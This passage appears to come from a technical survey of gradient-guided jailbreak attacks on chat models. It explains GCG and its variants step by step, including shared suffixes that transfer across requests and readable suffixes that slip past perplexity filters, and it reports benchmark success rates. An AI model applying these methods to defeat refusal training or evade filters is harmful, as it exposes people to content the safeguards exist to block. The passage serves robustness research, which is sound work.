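### Ranking by direction first

*TAO-Attack* also points out that a distant token can get a good score even if it lies in a poor direction. The predicted decrease is the length of the gradient times the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, so a long step can make up for a small cosine.

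Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains a token e at (3, 3). Its predicted change is −2, twice as good as b's, but its true change is +2.5. Its cosine is only 0.50, compared with 0.80 for b.

*TAO-Attack* first keeps the tokens with the highest cosines at each position. It then samples from them, favouring those with a larger predicted decrease, and tests the sampled replacements exactly. The first stage ranks b above e, but it doesn't solve the problem with c, whose cosine is 0.89, because c lies in a better direction than b but much too far away. The second stage favours c even more because its step is long. The method separates direction from distance but doesn't penalise distance, although its theoretical limit includes a distance term.

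In a test on Llama 2, the new ranking raised the success rate from 55% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 687 to 620. The baseline was a version of GCG with the same sampling rule, so the sampling doesn't explain the gain. Every success rate in this experiment is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with a test of 20 requests. If there were 20, the new ranking succeeded on only two more requests than the baseline.

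Changing the loss had a larger effect. The researchers dropped a target text in which the model admits that its answer is harmful, and added their penalty for a refusal after the target opening. The success rate rose from 65% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 620 to 261. Another loss term discourages the model's current continuation when it begins with the target opening but doesn't really answer. Adding it reduced the average to 243 steps.

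*Faster-GCG* reports a test of the complete TAO method on five models, with 64 candidates per step for each attack. TAO averaged 66.7%, GCG 65.8% and Faster-GCG 69.5%. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that TAO's advantage depends heavily on the setup.

### Where the useful tokens rank

The near-zero agreement in *Faster-GCG* applies only to tokens already shortlisted using the gradient. An estimate can separate promising tokens from the rest of the vocabulary without ranking the promising ones correctly.

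In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how often the gradient identifies the best replacement in attacks on dense retrievers, which search for documents by comparing numerical representations of queries and passages. The gradient ranked the best replacement first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. A random ranking would put it in the top ten about 0.03% of the time with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size they use as an example. The estimate may work better on these retrievers than on an aligned chat model, because the retrievers are much smaller and the attack's loss is a simple similarity score.

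Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, studied the ranking in Gemma 2 2B, a language model. They wanted to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, a direction in the model's internal state that tends to respond to a recognisable pattern. One such feature responds to text about magnets. The search uses the same estimate as GCG, with the feature's activation in place of the loss.

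One experiment took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 features and tested new replacements at each step. Half came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient ranks, and half came from the model's predictions of which tokens were likely in that position. Within the top 1,024, replacements that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated in the best ranks.

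Among the tokens chosen from the model's predictions, many improvements had only middling gradient ranks, and some, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, had the worst. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among those with better ranks, so the gradient estimate was still informative.

The search method ADAPT relies only partly on the gradient. It first builds prompts token by token from the model's predictions, then uses gradient-guided replacements in half of its rounds and predicted tokens in the other half. It achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features. GCG's results varied considerably with its starting point, and even between runs that started from the same prompt, so an unknown part of ADAPT's advantage comes from its different starting point.

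The study also compared GCG with BEAST, a search that uses no gradients and adds likely tokens to the end of a prompt. GCG did better on 56.4% of the features, mostly in the model's earlier layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last layers. The two searches differ in more than their use of gradients, but the result shows that a gradient-free method can be competitive on this task.

### Adjusting the backward pass

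The distance penalty and the direction-first ranking both start from the ordinary gradient. In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) change how the attacker computes it. They compare text attacks to attacks on image classifiers with hidden weights, where the attacker uses the gradient of a substitute model and hopes that it resembles the real one. The gradient in a text attack is also a substitute, because it treats one-hot vectors as if they could change smoothly, while the attacker wants to know the effect of replacing a whole token. They adapted two techniques from image attacks to make the gradient a better estimate of that effect.

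A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which computes an adjustment to its input and adds it:

z_next = z + R(z).

Each block uses a module R to compute an adjustment to the model's internal state z, then adds the adjustment to z. In the backward pass, the gradient returns to z both through R and through the skip connection, which bypasses R. The Language Skip Gradient Method (LSGM) halves the part that passes through R in every block. The model and the loss stay the same, so only the shortlist of candidate replacements changes.

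The researchers tested LSGM on 100 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat. The match rate, the share of attacks that made the model produce the target text exactly, rose from 54% to 72%. The success rate according to HarmBench's judge rose from 38% to 62%. When they reduced the part of the gradient from the skip connections instead, both rates fell to zero.

They found two possible reasons. The first is that in most blocks, the gradients from the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions and weakened each other. The second comes from an experiment in which they changed a random adversarial token, recorded the model's internal states, and copied these into a run on the original prompt one route at a time. Copying the skip connection's state changed the loss much more than copying the module's output. They took this as evidence that adversarial information travels mainly through the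 skip connections. However, a skip connection carries the combined output of all the earlier blocks, so replacing its state is a much bigger change than replacing one module's output.

The other technique, Language Intermediate Level Attack (LILA), uses the progress the attack has already made. At a middle layer, it subtracts the model's current internal state from its state at the start of the attack. If the attack has lowered the loss, this difference points roughly back towards higher loss, as a gradient does. LILA scales the difference to the gradient's length, replaces the gradient with it, and continues the backward pass from there.

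Doing this for the whole layer made the attack worse, with a match rate of 44%. To find out why, the researchers changed adversarial tokens at random and checked how well each direction tracked the loss. Across the whole layer, the correlation was above 0.8 for the real gradient in later layers, but never above 0.5 for the substitute. But the substitute did better at the positions of individual target tokens. LILA therefore replaces the gradient at only one token position, which raised the match rate to 70% and the success rate to 59%.

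Combining LSGM and LILA helped on all four models:

| Model | Match rate, GCG | Match rate, combined | Success rate, GCG | Success rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54% | 87% | 38% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37% | 62% | 33% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73% | 94% | 74% | 93% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 60% | 81% | 59% | 68% |

On the Llama and Mistral models, these attacks tested 20 candidates per step. Ordinary GCG with 512 candidates reached a match rate of 60% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and took 85 minutes per request instead of three. On this model, changing the gradient improved the match rate much more than testing about 25 times as many candidates did. On Mistral, testing 512 candidates raised ordinary GCG's match rate to 95%, about the same as the combined method achieved with 20.

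Results also varied greatly between runs. Li and colleagues made ten attempts to find a single suffix that worked on many requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat. GCG's success rate ranged from 0.4% to 55.8% and averaged 26.7%, while the combined method's ranged from 35.2% to 86.9% and averaged 60.3%. The ranges overlap, but the difference between the averages is probably too large to be due to chance.

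### Replacing the backward pass with a prediction

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, remove the backward pass altogether. They train a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass:

predicted gradient = A·h + b,

where h is the internal state, and A and b are numbers learned from examples. For attacks on HarmBench requests, the examples came from GCG runs on 80 other requests. The researchers recorded 26 versions of the suffix from each run and made seven altered copies of each version, for a total of 16,640 examples. The formula predicts only the gradient's direction at each position, which is enough to rank the tokens there.

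The rest of GCG stays the same, including the exact tests of the shortlisted tokens.

| Model | Test set | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |

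The success rates are the same within the margin of error. Where the attacks worked, the predicted gradient produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. The attacks ran for only 25 steps with a common target opening, so they don't show whether the predictions remain good enough in a long search. The formula also needs retraining for each model and type of request.

The predicted gradients were not especially accurate. Ciosek and colleagues also used them to shift embeddings directly, without choosing real tokens, and in one such experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine between the predicted and exact gradients was about 0.4. When an embedding attack took ten gradient steps on the same model, its success rate on HarmBench was 72.1% with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. An embedding attack follows the gradient without testing the result, while GCG tests its candidates before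 accepting one. These tests are the most likely reason that the token attack lost so little when its gradient became less accurate.

Another possible reason is that all the token attacks had the same target opening, and some tokens may help produce it after almost any request. The formula could learn to favour those tokens without predicting much about the particular prompt.

### How much the gradient contributes

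The most direct way to measure the gradient's contribution is to replace the shortlist with random tokens and keep everything else the same, including the number of exact tests. Ciosek and colleagues instead use a baseline that fills the whole suffix with random tokens and does no search, so its low success rates show the value of searching but not of the gradient. *How Perturbations Propagate* pairs each successful replacement with one random token at the same position, but doesn't search among random tokens for the best one.

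Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with and without gradient guidance in *May I have your Attention?*, a study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes for someone else. Some runs did better with guidance and others without it, but the average loss curves were nearly the same. They argue from this that the ordinary gradient adds little to the search.

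This seems to conflict with the large gains that Li and colleagues got from changing the gradient, but the number of tests may explain much of the difference. Suppose 1% of all replacements would lower the loss, compared with 5% of those on a gradient-based shortlist. With 20 tests, the chance of finding at least one improvement is 18% for random tokens and 64% for shortlisted ones. With 512 tests, it is over 99% for both. The percentages are invented, but in general a weak signal matters most when the attacker can run only a few tests.

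The calculation does not account for the size of the improvements. Cardoso and colleagues found the largest improvements among the best-ranked tokens, so a gradient can still speed up a search that would find some improvement without it. But a misleading gradient can be worse than none, because a bad shortlist can keep excluding useful tokens that random sampling would eventually reach. This may be why Li and colleagues' attack failed completely when they reduced the skip connections' contribution to the gradient.

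The REINFORCE experiments by Geisler and colleagues support the same conclusion, since better ranking of the candidates helped more than the gradient did. The gradient therefore seems to work as a coarse filter that makes good candidates more common in the shortlist, and exact tests mostly determine which of them is chosen.

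## Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

GCG combines existing parts, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. HotFlip supplied the gradient estimate, and three later methods used it to search for short token sequences that steer a model. Their developers wanted to find errors in classifiers, test what models know and look for unwanted outputs, not to defeat refusal training.

### From universal triggers to ARCA

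HotFlip edits one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short sequence of tokens, called a trigger, that causes the same error on any input. They minimised the average loss over a whole data set:

minimise E[ℓ(target, f(trigger + input))].

The search starts with a repeated filler word such as "the". At each step it averages the gradient over a batch of inputs and shortlists tokens for every position in the trigger. It then goes through the positions from left to right, measures the loss of different combinations and keeps the best few.

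Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word cut it to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%. The researchers barred words that express a sentiment, because putting "amazing" before a bad review would make the task trivial. In another experiment, they averaged the gradients of two models, and the triggers also worked on a third model that the search had not used.

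*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search on models that fill in a blank, to find out what they know. Each prompt contained a film review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and the search looked for triggers that made words like "marvelous" likely in the blank when the review was positive. With the best prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly without further training, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

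AutoPrompt works on one trigger position at a time. It uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for that position, runs the model with each one, and keeps the best. It shortlists on one batch of examples and tests on another, which should make it less likely to keep a token that helps only with the first batch.

ARCA, which Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, can search for a prompt and an output together. An auditor could use it to look for a French prompt that a model continues in English, without choosing either text in advance. ARCA changes one token at a time to maximise

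φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x),

where φ measures how well the prompt x and output o fit the description. The second term favours outputs that the model is likely to produce, and λ sets its weight.

This search needs a better estimate than AutoPrompt's. The gradient at an output token reflects the token's effect on later tokens but not the token's own probability, so it is zero at the last output token. A single forward pass gives that probability exactly for every token in the vocabulary, and ARCA adds it to the estimate. For the remaining terms, ARCA averages gradients computed with several random tokens at the position, whereas AutoPrompt uses only the current token. Jones and colleagues conjecture that the average is more accurate for distant tokens.

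In one test, ARCA and AutoPrompt searched for prompts that GPT-2 would continue with a given three-token text. ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt 29%, counting only texts for which at least one run of any method succeeded. The output was fixed in this test, so the gain came entirely from averaging the gradients. When the search also had to find a suitable output, AutoPrompt never succeeded.

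GCG uses neither of these refinements. It keeps AutoPrompt's simpler estimate and changes how the search chooses a position.

### One round of the search

Suppose the request is "write a poem about rain" and the target opening is "Sure, here is a poem about rain:". The suffix starts as 20 filler tokens. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one round has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the target opening, then compute the gradient of the loss at each of the 20 suffix positions.
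2. At each position, shortlist the k = 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make B = 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a random position and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy and measure the exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

Shortlisting reduces the 640,000 possible single-token replacements to 20 × 256 = 5,120, less than 1% of the total. The search then tests about a tenth of the shortlisted replacements.

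The copies are independent random draws, so a few are identical, and a round tests about 487 different replacements on average. A round has less than a 10% chance of testing the best replacement on the shortlist, but over a 99% chance of testing at least one of the best 1%. Testing all 5,120 would take ten times as much computation for a small improvement in each round. Random sampling also makes sense because, as Faster-GCG's measurements showed, the gradient is a poor predictor of how tokens rank within the shortlist.

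A full run has 500 rounds, with a total of 500 backward passes and 256,000 candidate tests. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, report an average time of about 75 minutes. They cut this to a fifth by processing the text before the suffix once and reusing the result, since that text is the same for every candidate.

### Choosing among all positions

AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements only there. GCG tests about 26 replacements at each of the 20 positions, then makes the single substitution with the lowest measured loss. If only four positions offered an improvement, a search that picked one position at random would waste 80% of its rounds.

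Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 exact strings and 100 instructions from AdvBench, using the same k, B and number of rounds. For the strings, the adversarial tokens made up the user's entire message, while for the instructions they formed a suffix.

| Model | Test | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Exact string | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B | Instruction | 95% | 99% |
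| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Exact string | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Instruction | 45% | 56% |

Choosing among all positions made a large difference for exact strings and a much smaller one for instructions. Exact strings average 16 tokens in this data set, and a near miss counts as a failure, so the quality of the search matters more.

The settings may have put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. It draws its candidates from a shortlist of 256 tokens at a single position, so 512 tests must include repeats. If the researchers applied the same settings literally, AutoPrompt tried at most 256 different replacements per round, about half as many as GCG. That could explain part of the gap between 25 and 88, but probably not all of it.

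### One suffix for many requests and models

GCG can also search for a single suffix that works on many requests. Each request has its own target opening and therefore its own loss. The search sums the gradients to make the shortlists and sums the losses to choose the best copy. Before summing the gradients, it scales them down to a common maximum length so that one request with a very large gradient doesn't determine the whole shortlist.

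The search starts with one request and adds another each time the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start. They don't explain why, but a suffix that already works on several requests is probably a better starting point for the next one than a row of exclamation marks. The early rounds also take less computation, since testing 512 copies on one request takes 512 forward passes, compared with 12,800 for 25 requests.

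*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence for this explanation. Starting GCG from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised its success rate on Llama 2 from 54% to 68% and cut the average number of rounds from 510 to 64.

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. AutoPrompt also succeeded on 98% with Vicuna, but on only 35% with Llama 2.

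The result on Llama 2 is surprising because GCG succeeded on only 56% of instructions with a separate suffix for each. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across seven models, where GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4, averaged 64.3% with separate suffixes and 80.3% with a shared suffix on new requests. A shared suffix gets more computation because every version has to be tested on many requests. It also can't lower the total loss much by copying part of one target opening, a shortcut that Thompson and Sklar saw in separate searches.

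A single shared suffix is still weak evidence about GCG as a whole, because the method's success rate varied widely across the ten repeated runs on Llama 2 described earlier.

The same procedure works with several models at once, which is done to find suffixes that transfer to others. If the models have the same tokenizer, each gradient has one entry per token in the same vocabulary, so the search can add the gradients directly. Gradients with respect to embeddings can't be combined this way, because each model has its own embedding table. Zou and colleagues combined two sizes of Vicuna, and added two Guanaco models in another run.

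### Stalls and rising loss

In the published algorithm, GCG moves to the best copy it tested in each round, even if that copy is worse than the current suffix. Late in a search, few replacements may still lower the loss. If only five of the 5,120 shortlisted replacements would do so, a round has about a 39% chance of testing at least one of them. In the other 61% of rounds, the loss would usually rise.

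Keeping the old suffix whenever every copy is worse would prevent these increases, but it could also trap the search. Suppose a toy suffix has two tokens and these losses:

| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| good day | 2 |
| thank day | 3 |
| good you | 3 |
| thank you | 1 |

No single replacement improves "good day", but changing both tokens to get "thank you" would. A search that rejects every increase in loss would never leave "good day". GCG would move to one of the mixed phrases, and could then reach "thank you" in the next round. It could also return to "good day" if the random sample missed the better replacement.

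Simulated annealing is a common way to manage this trade-off. It accepts a worse candidate with some probability, which usually falls as the search goes on. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version called T-GCG on a small Llama 3.2 model. The success rate reached 73.6% when judged only by how the reply began, but a judge that considered the reply's meaning was much stricter. The paper calls the improvements modest, and more exploration seemed to weaken the search. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, GCG succeeded on 68% of requests with annealing and 69% without it on Llama 2, but each round took less than a third of the time with annealing.

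More rounds do not always help. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on four models, the loss fell quickly in the first half of the run and flattened out in the second. Success on other models rose at first and then declined, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specific to the original four.

### Choosing positions and remembering gradients

Li, Hao and colleagues propose MAGIC, which changes how GCG chooses positions. GCG's estimate leaves out the current token's gradient entry. This doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within a position, but the entry differs between positions. Suppose the best new token has an entry of −0.5 at two positions, while the current tokens have entries of 0.4 and −0.6. Subtracting the current entry from the new one gives a predicted change of −0.9 at the first position and +0.1 at the second, but GCG is equally likely to test either one.

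MAGIC considers only positions where the current token's gradient entry is positive. In the 1,000 rounds of ordinary GCG that the researchers examined, the winning replacements had usually removed such tokens. MAGIC also changes several tokens in each copy. If j positions qualify, it picks about √j of them at random, so it changes three tokens when nine positions qualify.

On Llama 2, MAGIC raised the success rate from 54% to 74% and cut the average number of rounds from 510 to 334. (The paper's introduction gives 80%, but its abstract and tables give 74%.) These figures cover both changes together, so they don't show how much the choice of positions contributes. GCG already succeeded on at least 92% of requests on the three other models, which left little room for improvement.

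MAC, by Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, adds a memory of earlier gradients. It replaces the current gradient with a running average:

g ← μg + (1 − μ)g_new.

With μ = 0.6, the newest gradient gets 40% of the weight, and the weight of each older one is multiplied by 0.6 every round. If a token's average entry was −2 and its new entry is +1, the updated value is −0.8, so the token may stay on the shortlist. Averaging smooths out noise, but the older gradients describe suffixes that the search has since changed. That may be why a μ of 0.8 gave worse results than 0.6 in most of the tests on Vicuna.

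Zhang and Wei ran short searches of 20 rounds and judged success by word matching. For separate suffixes on Vicuna, the success rate was 75.0% with GCG and 76.0% with momentum added. For shared suffixes, the average rose from 38.1% to 48.6%, but this difference could be due to chance because the averages come from five runs with standard deviations of 15.0 and 8.7 points.

The baseline may also be weaker than Zou and colleagues' original multi-request search, which adds up the gradients of all the current requests. MAC goes through the requests in turn and uses momentum to carry information between them. Without momentum, each shortlist depends on a single request.

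### Screening candidates and combining replacements

Probe sampling reduces the cost of the exact tests by having a much smaller model, GPT-2 in the main experiments, screen the candidates first. GPT-2 computes a loss for all 512 copies, while the target model computes the loss for a small random sample, the probe set. The method compares how the two models rank the probe set:

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

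where n is the size of the probe set and d is the difference between a copy's two ranks. The target model then tests only the copies that GPT-2 ranks best. Their number is (1 − α)B/R, where R is a fixed divisor, with a minimum of one. The search keeps the best copy from these and the probe set.

If B is 512 and R is 8, the method keeps six copies when α is 0.9 and 32 when α is 0.5. The formula gives an α of 0 only when the two rankings are exactly opposite, although the paper describes 0 as no agreement. Two unrelated rankings give an α of about 0.5 on average, so the method discards most of the copies even when GPT-2's ranking is not useful.

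On Llama 2, probe sampling cut the time per round from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds and raised the success rate from 69% to 81%. It is not obvious why a faster approximation would find better suffixes, but the researchers suggest that the added randomness helps a greedy search, much as it helps when training a neural network. The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of small model. In a separate comparison, it was 91% with a compact Llama model and 57% with Flan-T5, which was worse than using no screening.

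After testing single replacements, I-GCG, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), merges the best few one by one. If the best three change positions 2, 7 and 11, it tests a suffix with the first change, one with the first two and one with all three, then keeps the best. The extra tests are necessary because two replacements that each lower the loss may raise it when combined.

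In the "good day" example, merging the two single replacements would produce "thank you" in one round, even though each replacement raises the loss on its own. MAGIC could also make both replacements at once, but only if it happened to choose the right token for both positions in the same copy.

### Adding attention to the loss

AttnGCG keeps GCG's search and changes the loss. As a language model produces each token, it gives different weights, called attention scores, to the tokens before it. While running GCG on Llama 2, Wang and colleagues noticed that attention to the suffix rose along with the success rate, while attention to the request and the system message generally fell. They therefore added a term that rewards attention to the suffix:

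L = w_t × (token-forcing loss) − w_a × (average attention to the suffix).

The average covers the attention from the target opening's tokens in the model's last layer, and w_t and w_a weight the terms.

Across seven models, the average success rate as scored by the GPT-4 judge rose from 64.3% to 70.6%, with gains ranging from one point on a Mistral model to 12 points on Gemma 7B. For shared suffixes on new requests, the average rose from 80.3% to 91.7%. The new term also narrowed the gap between the success rates measured by word matching and by the GPT-4 judge from 9.8 to 7.4 points, which suggests that fewer replies left out the usual refusal phrases but still failed to answer.

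Wang and colleagues argue that shifting attention away from the request is the key to a successful attack. Their comparison with AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, shows that this can't be the whole explanation. AutoDAN's prompts drew attention away from the request much more strongly than AttnGCG's, but succeeded on only 35% of requests on Llama 2, compared with 58% for AttnGCG. The researchers point out that a model may give an irrelevant answer when it attends too little to the request. The token-forcing term helps prevent this because the target opening names the task.

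### Comparing the variants

Li, Hao and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same 50 requests against Llama 2, with up to 1,000 rounds each. In the I-GCG row with extras, the attack also uses a starting suffix from an easier request and a different target text.

| Method | Success rate | Average rounds | Time per round | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 | 8.9 s | 76 min |
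| MAC | 56% | 503 | 8.9 s | 75 min |
| Probe sampling | 60% | 429 | 3.4 s | 24 min |
| I-GCG, merging only | 72% | 418 | not given | not given |
| MAGIC | 74% | 334 | 8.9 s | 50 min |
| I-GCG with extras | 100% | 55 | 9.3 s | 9 min |

Another table in the same paper gives 56% for probe sampling. With either figure, the comparison confirms the method's speed but shows a much smaller gain in success than the 12 points its developers reported. Momentum again made little difference with separate suffixes. The two methods that can change several tokens at once improved the success rate most, and MAGIC succeeded on one more request out of 50 than I-GCG's merging.

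The short time for I-GCG with extras is close to the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round, so it appears to leave out the search for the starting suffix. This matters less in a large test than in an attack on a single request, because an attacker can reuse the suffix on many requests.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because even the GCG baseline varies. With separate suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues report 56%, the probe sampling paper 69%, and Wang and colleagues 48% with their GPT-4 judge. That spread is as large as most of the reported improvements. GCG's results also depend on its settings, and tuning them in *Claudini* (2026) lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. A variant that beats GCG at its default settings might therefore not beat well-tuned GCG.

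## Which tokens the search may try

An attack must specify which tokens it may try at each position. Restricting this set can reduce the number of tests, ensure that a user could type the adversarial tokens, and keep the text readable, but it can also exclude the tokens that work best.

### The length of the shortlist

GCG first shortlists the k tokens with the best gradient entries at each position. If k is 1, a 20-token suffix has only 20 possible replacements, and the gradient alone determines them. If k is V, the vocabulary size, the gradient has no influence, and GCG becomes a random search that computes the exact loss of each replacement it samples.

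Suppose the best replacement ranks 100th by gradient at its position. With k = 50, GCG can't find it. With k = 256, a round of 512 tests has a 9.5% chance of including it. With k = 32,000, the whole vocabulary in this example, the chance is 0.08%. A longer shortlist protects against errors in the gradient, but each token on it is less likely to be tested.

The value of k also has a lower limit. Zou and colleagues limit the number of tests to k times the number of positions, since any more would only repeat replacements. With 512 tests and 20 positions, k must be at least 26.

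The evidence on gradient ranks doesn't establish a single best number of tokens to try at each position. In the attacks on document retrievers described earlier, the ten top-ranked tokens would include the best replacement more than half the time, but Cardoso and colleagues found improvements throughout the top 1,024 ranks.

### Synonyms and character sets

Attacks on text classifiers often use much smaller candidate sets. If an attack may only replace words with synonyms, "a good film" can become "a fine film" but not "a bad film", so the correct label stays the same. With ten synonyms for each of 20 words, a text has about 7 × 10^20 possible versions (11^20), compared with about 10^90 for an unrestricted 20-token suffix. Attacks that edit characters choose from an alphabet.

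A synonym list is of little use for writing an adversarial suffix, because the suffix starts as filler and has no meaning to preserve. Geisler and colleagues note that GCG still only tries tokens made of ASCII characters (basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks), which excludes accented letters and all non-Latin scripts.

### Sequences that survive as text

A vocabulary also contains special tokens that don't stand for ordinary text, such as the markers that open and close a chat turn. An attack that inserted these markers could end the user's turn and write the start of the reply itself. But a properly built service treats a typed copy of a marker as ordinary characters, so someone who controls only the user's text can't insert them. The candidate set therefore has to leave them out. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko,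 Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) states the underlying rule that the attacker can't change the chat template or prefill the reply.

Ordinary tokens can form invalid sequences too. A sequence is valid only if converting it to text and back returns the same tokens. The search works with token IDs, but a user sends text, which the tokenizer splits again. If a vocabulary contains "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", the search might put the first two side by side, and the tokenizer may then turn their text into the single token "sunflower". In that case the suffix is one token shorter, every later token moves one position earlier, and the search has measured the loss on a sequence the model never receives. In an example from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), "abc" and "def" come back as "abcd" and "ef", so the tokens change even though the length stays the same.

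Model-written text mostly passes this test. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking, cites measurements for Llama 2 in which fewer than 0.3% of tokens typically changed, though 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. The two figures are compatible because at 0.2% per token, the chance of at least one change in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%.

GCG's candidates fail much more often, probably because the search combines word pieces that rarely occur together. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, includes a filter that removed 56.4% of 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The filter in nanoGCG, another implementation, removed 54.7%. At the 56.4% rate, a round that starts with 512 candidates and doesn't replace the rejected ones has about 223 left to test.

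The check takes little time. In *Look It Up*, converting a sequence to text and back took 0.7 milliseconds on average, so 512 checks would take about 0.36 seconds, while a GCG round on Llama 2 took about nine seconds in the comparison of variants above.

An attack can turn each candidate into text, tokenise it again and measure the loss on the result, rather than reject candidates. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* does this and reports no noticeable effect on the success rate.

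### Perplexity

Most valid sequences are still gibberish. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where w₁ to wₙ are the text's tokens. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had a probability of 1/4. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text.

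*AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B have an average perplexity of 287,884, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. A limit on perplexity restricts the permitted edits, as an edit budget does, by requiring the text to stay readable. Such limits matter in practice because some defences reject text with a high perplexity.

### Candidates from a language model

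AutoDAN takes some of its guidance from the model's own predictions. (An unrelated attack with the same name evolves handwritten prompts; that is the AutoDAN in the comparison with AttnGCG above.) It writes a suffix from left to right, one token at a time. For each new position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

score = w × (estimated effect on log p(target)) + log p(token | text so far).

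The first term comes from the gradient, and w sets its weight. The attack shortlists the 512 tokens with the highest scores, runs the model with each one, and combines the exact log probabilities in a similar way. It then picks a token at random, favouring high scores, and repeats from there until the top candidate stops changing, which usually takes about four rounds per token.

Because the two terms are added, the target opening influences the choice of token more in some contexts than in others. After "a cup of", "tea" and "coffee" may be about equally likely, so a small advantage in making the target opening more likely can decide between them. After "straw", a model might give "berry" a probability of 0.98 and another token 0.0001. Their log probabilities differ by about 9.2, so the attack would choose the other token only if it had a very large advantage.

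Zhu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with GCG and with GCG-reg, a version of GCG that considers perplexity only in the exact tests. They used each attack to optimise a suffix for Vicuna-7B on 25 AdvBench requests, then tested the suffix on 25 others. They set a perplexity limit of 884, which 90% of ordinary prompts fell within.

| Attack | Average perplexity | Success without a limit | Success within the limit |
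|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG-reg | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GCG-reg can't pick a readable token if the gradient-based shortlist excludes it, which probably explains much of its poor result within the limit. When the researchers stopped using readability to choose AutoDAN's shortlist but kept it in the exact tests, perplexity rose above 100. Cardoso and colleagues also had little success with a penalty alone. They added a penalty for unlikely text to GCG's loss when searching for prompts that activate chosen features. Larger penalties made the search less effective, and human raters found the prompts from a moderate penalty no easier to interpret.

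Requiring readable suffixes lowered AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna by about eight percentage points compared with unrestricted GCG. But when each attack optimised its suffix on a single request, AutoDAN succeeded on 77.6% of the other requests and GCG on 44.0%, perhaps because a readable suffix is less closely tied to the request that produced it.

Llama 2 was harder to attack with readable text. With its usual weights, AutoDAN succeeded on 11.3% of new requests, and its suffixes had an average perplexity of 225. Putting more weight on the target opening raised these figures to 35.0% and 769. GCG succeeded on 11.7%, but that result may rest on very few runs. Its success rate on the requests used for optimisation was 33.3% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, which matches one success in three runs, although the paper describes ten runs.

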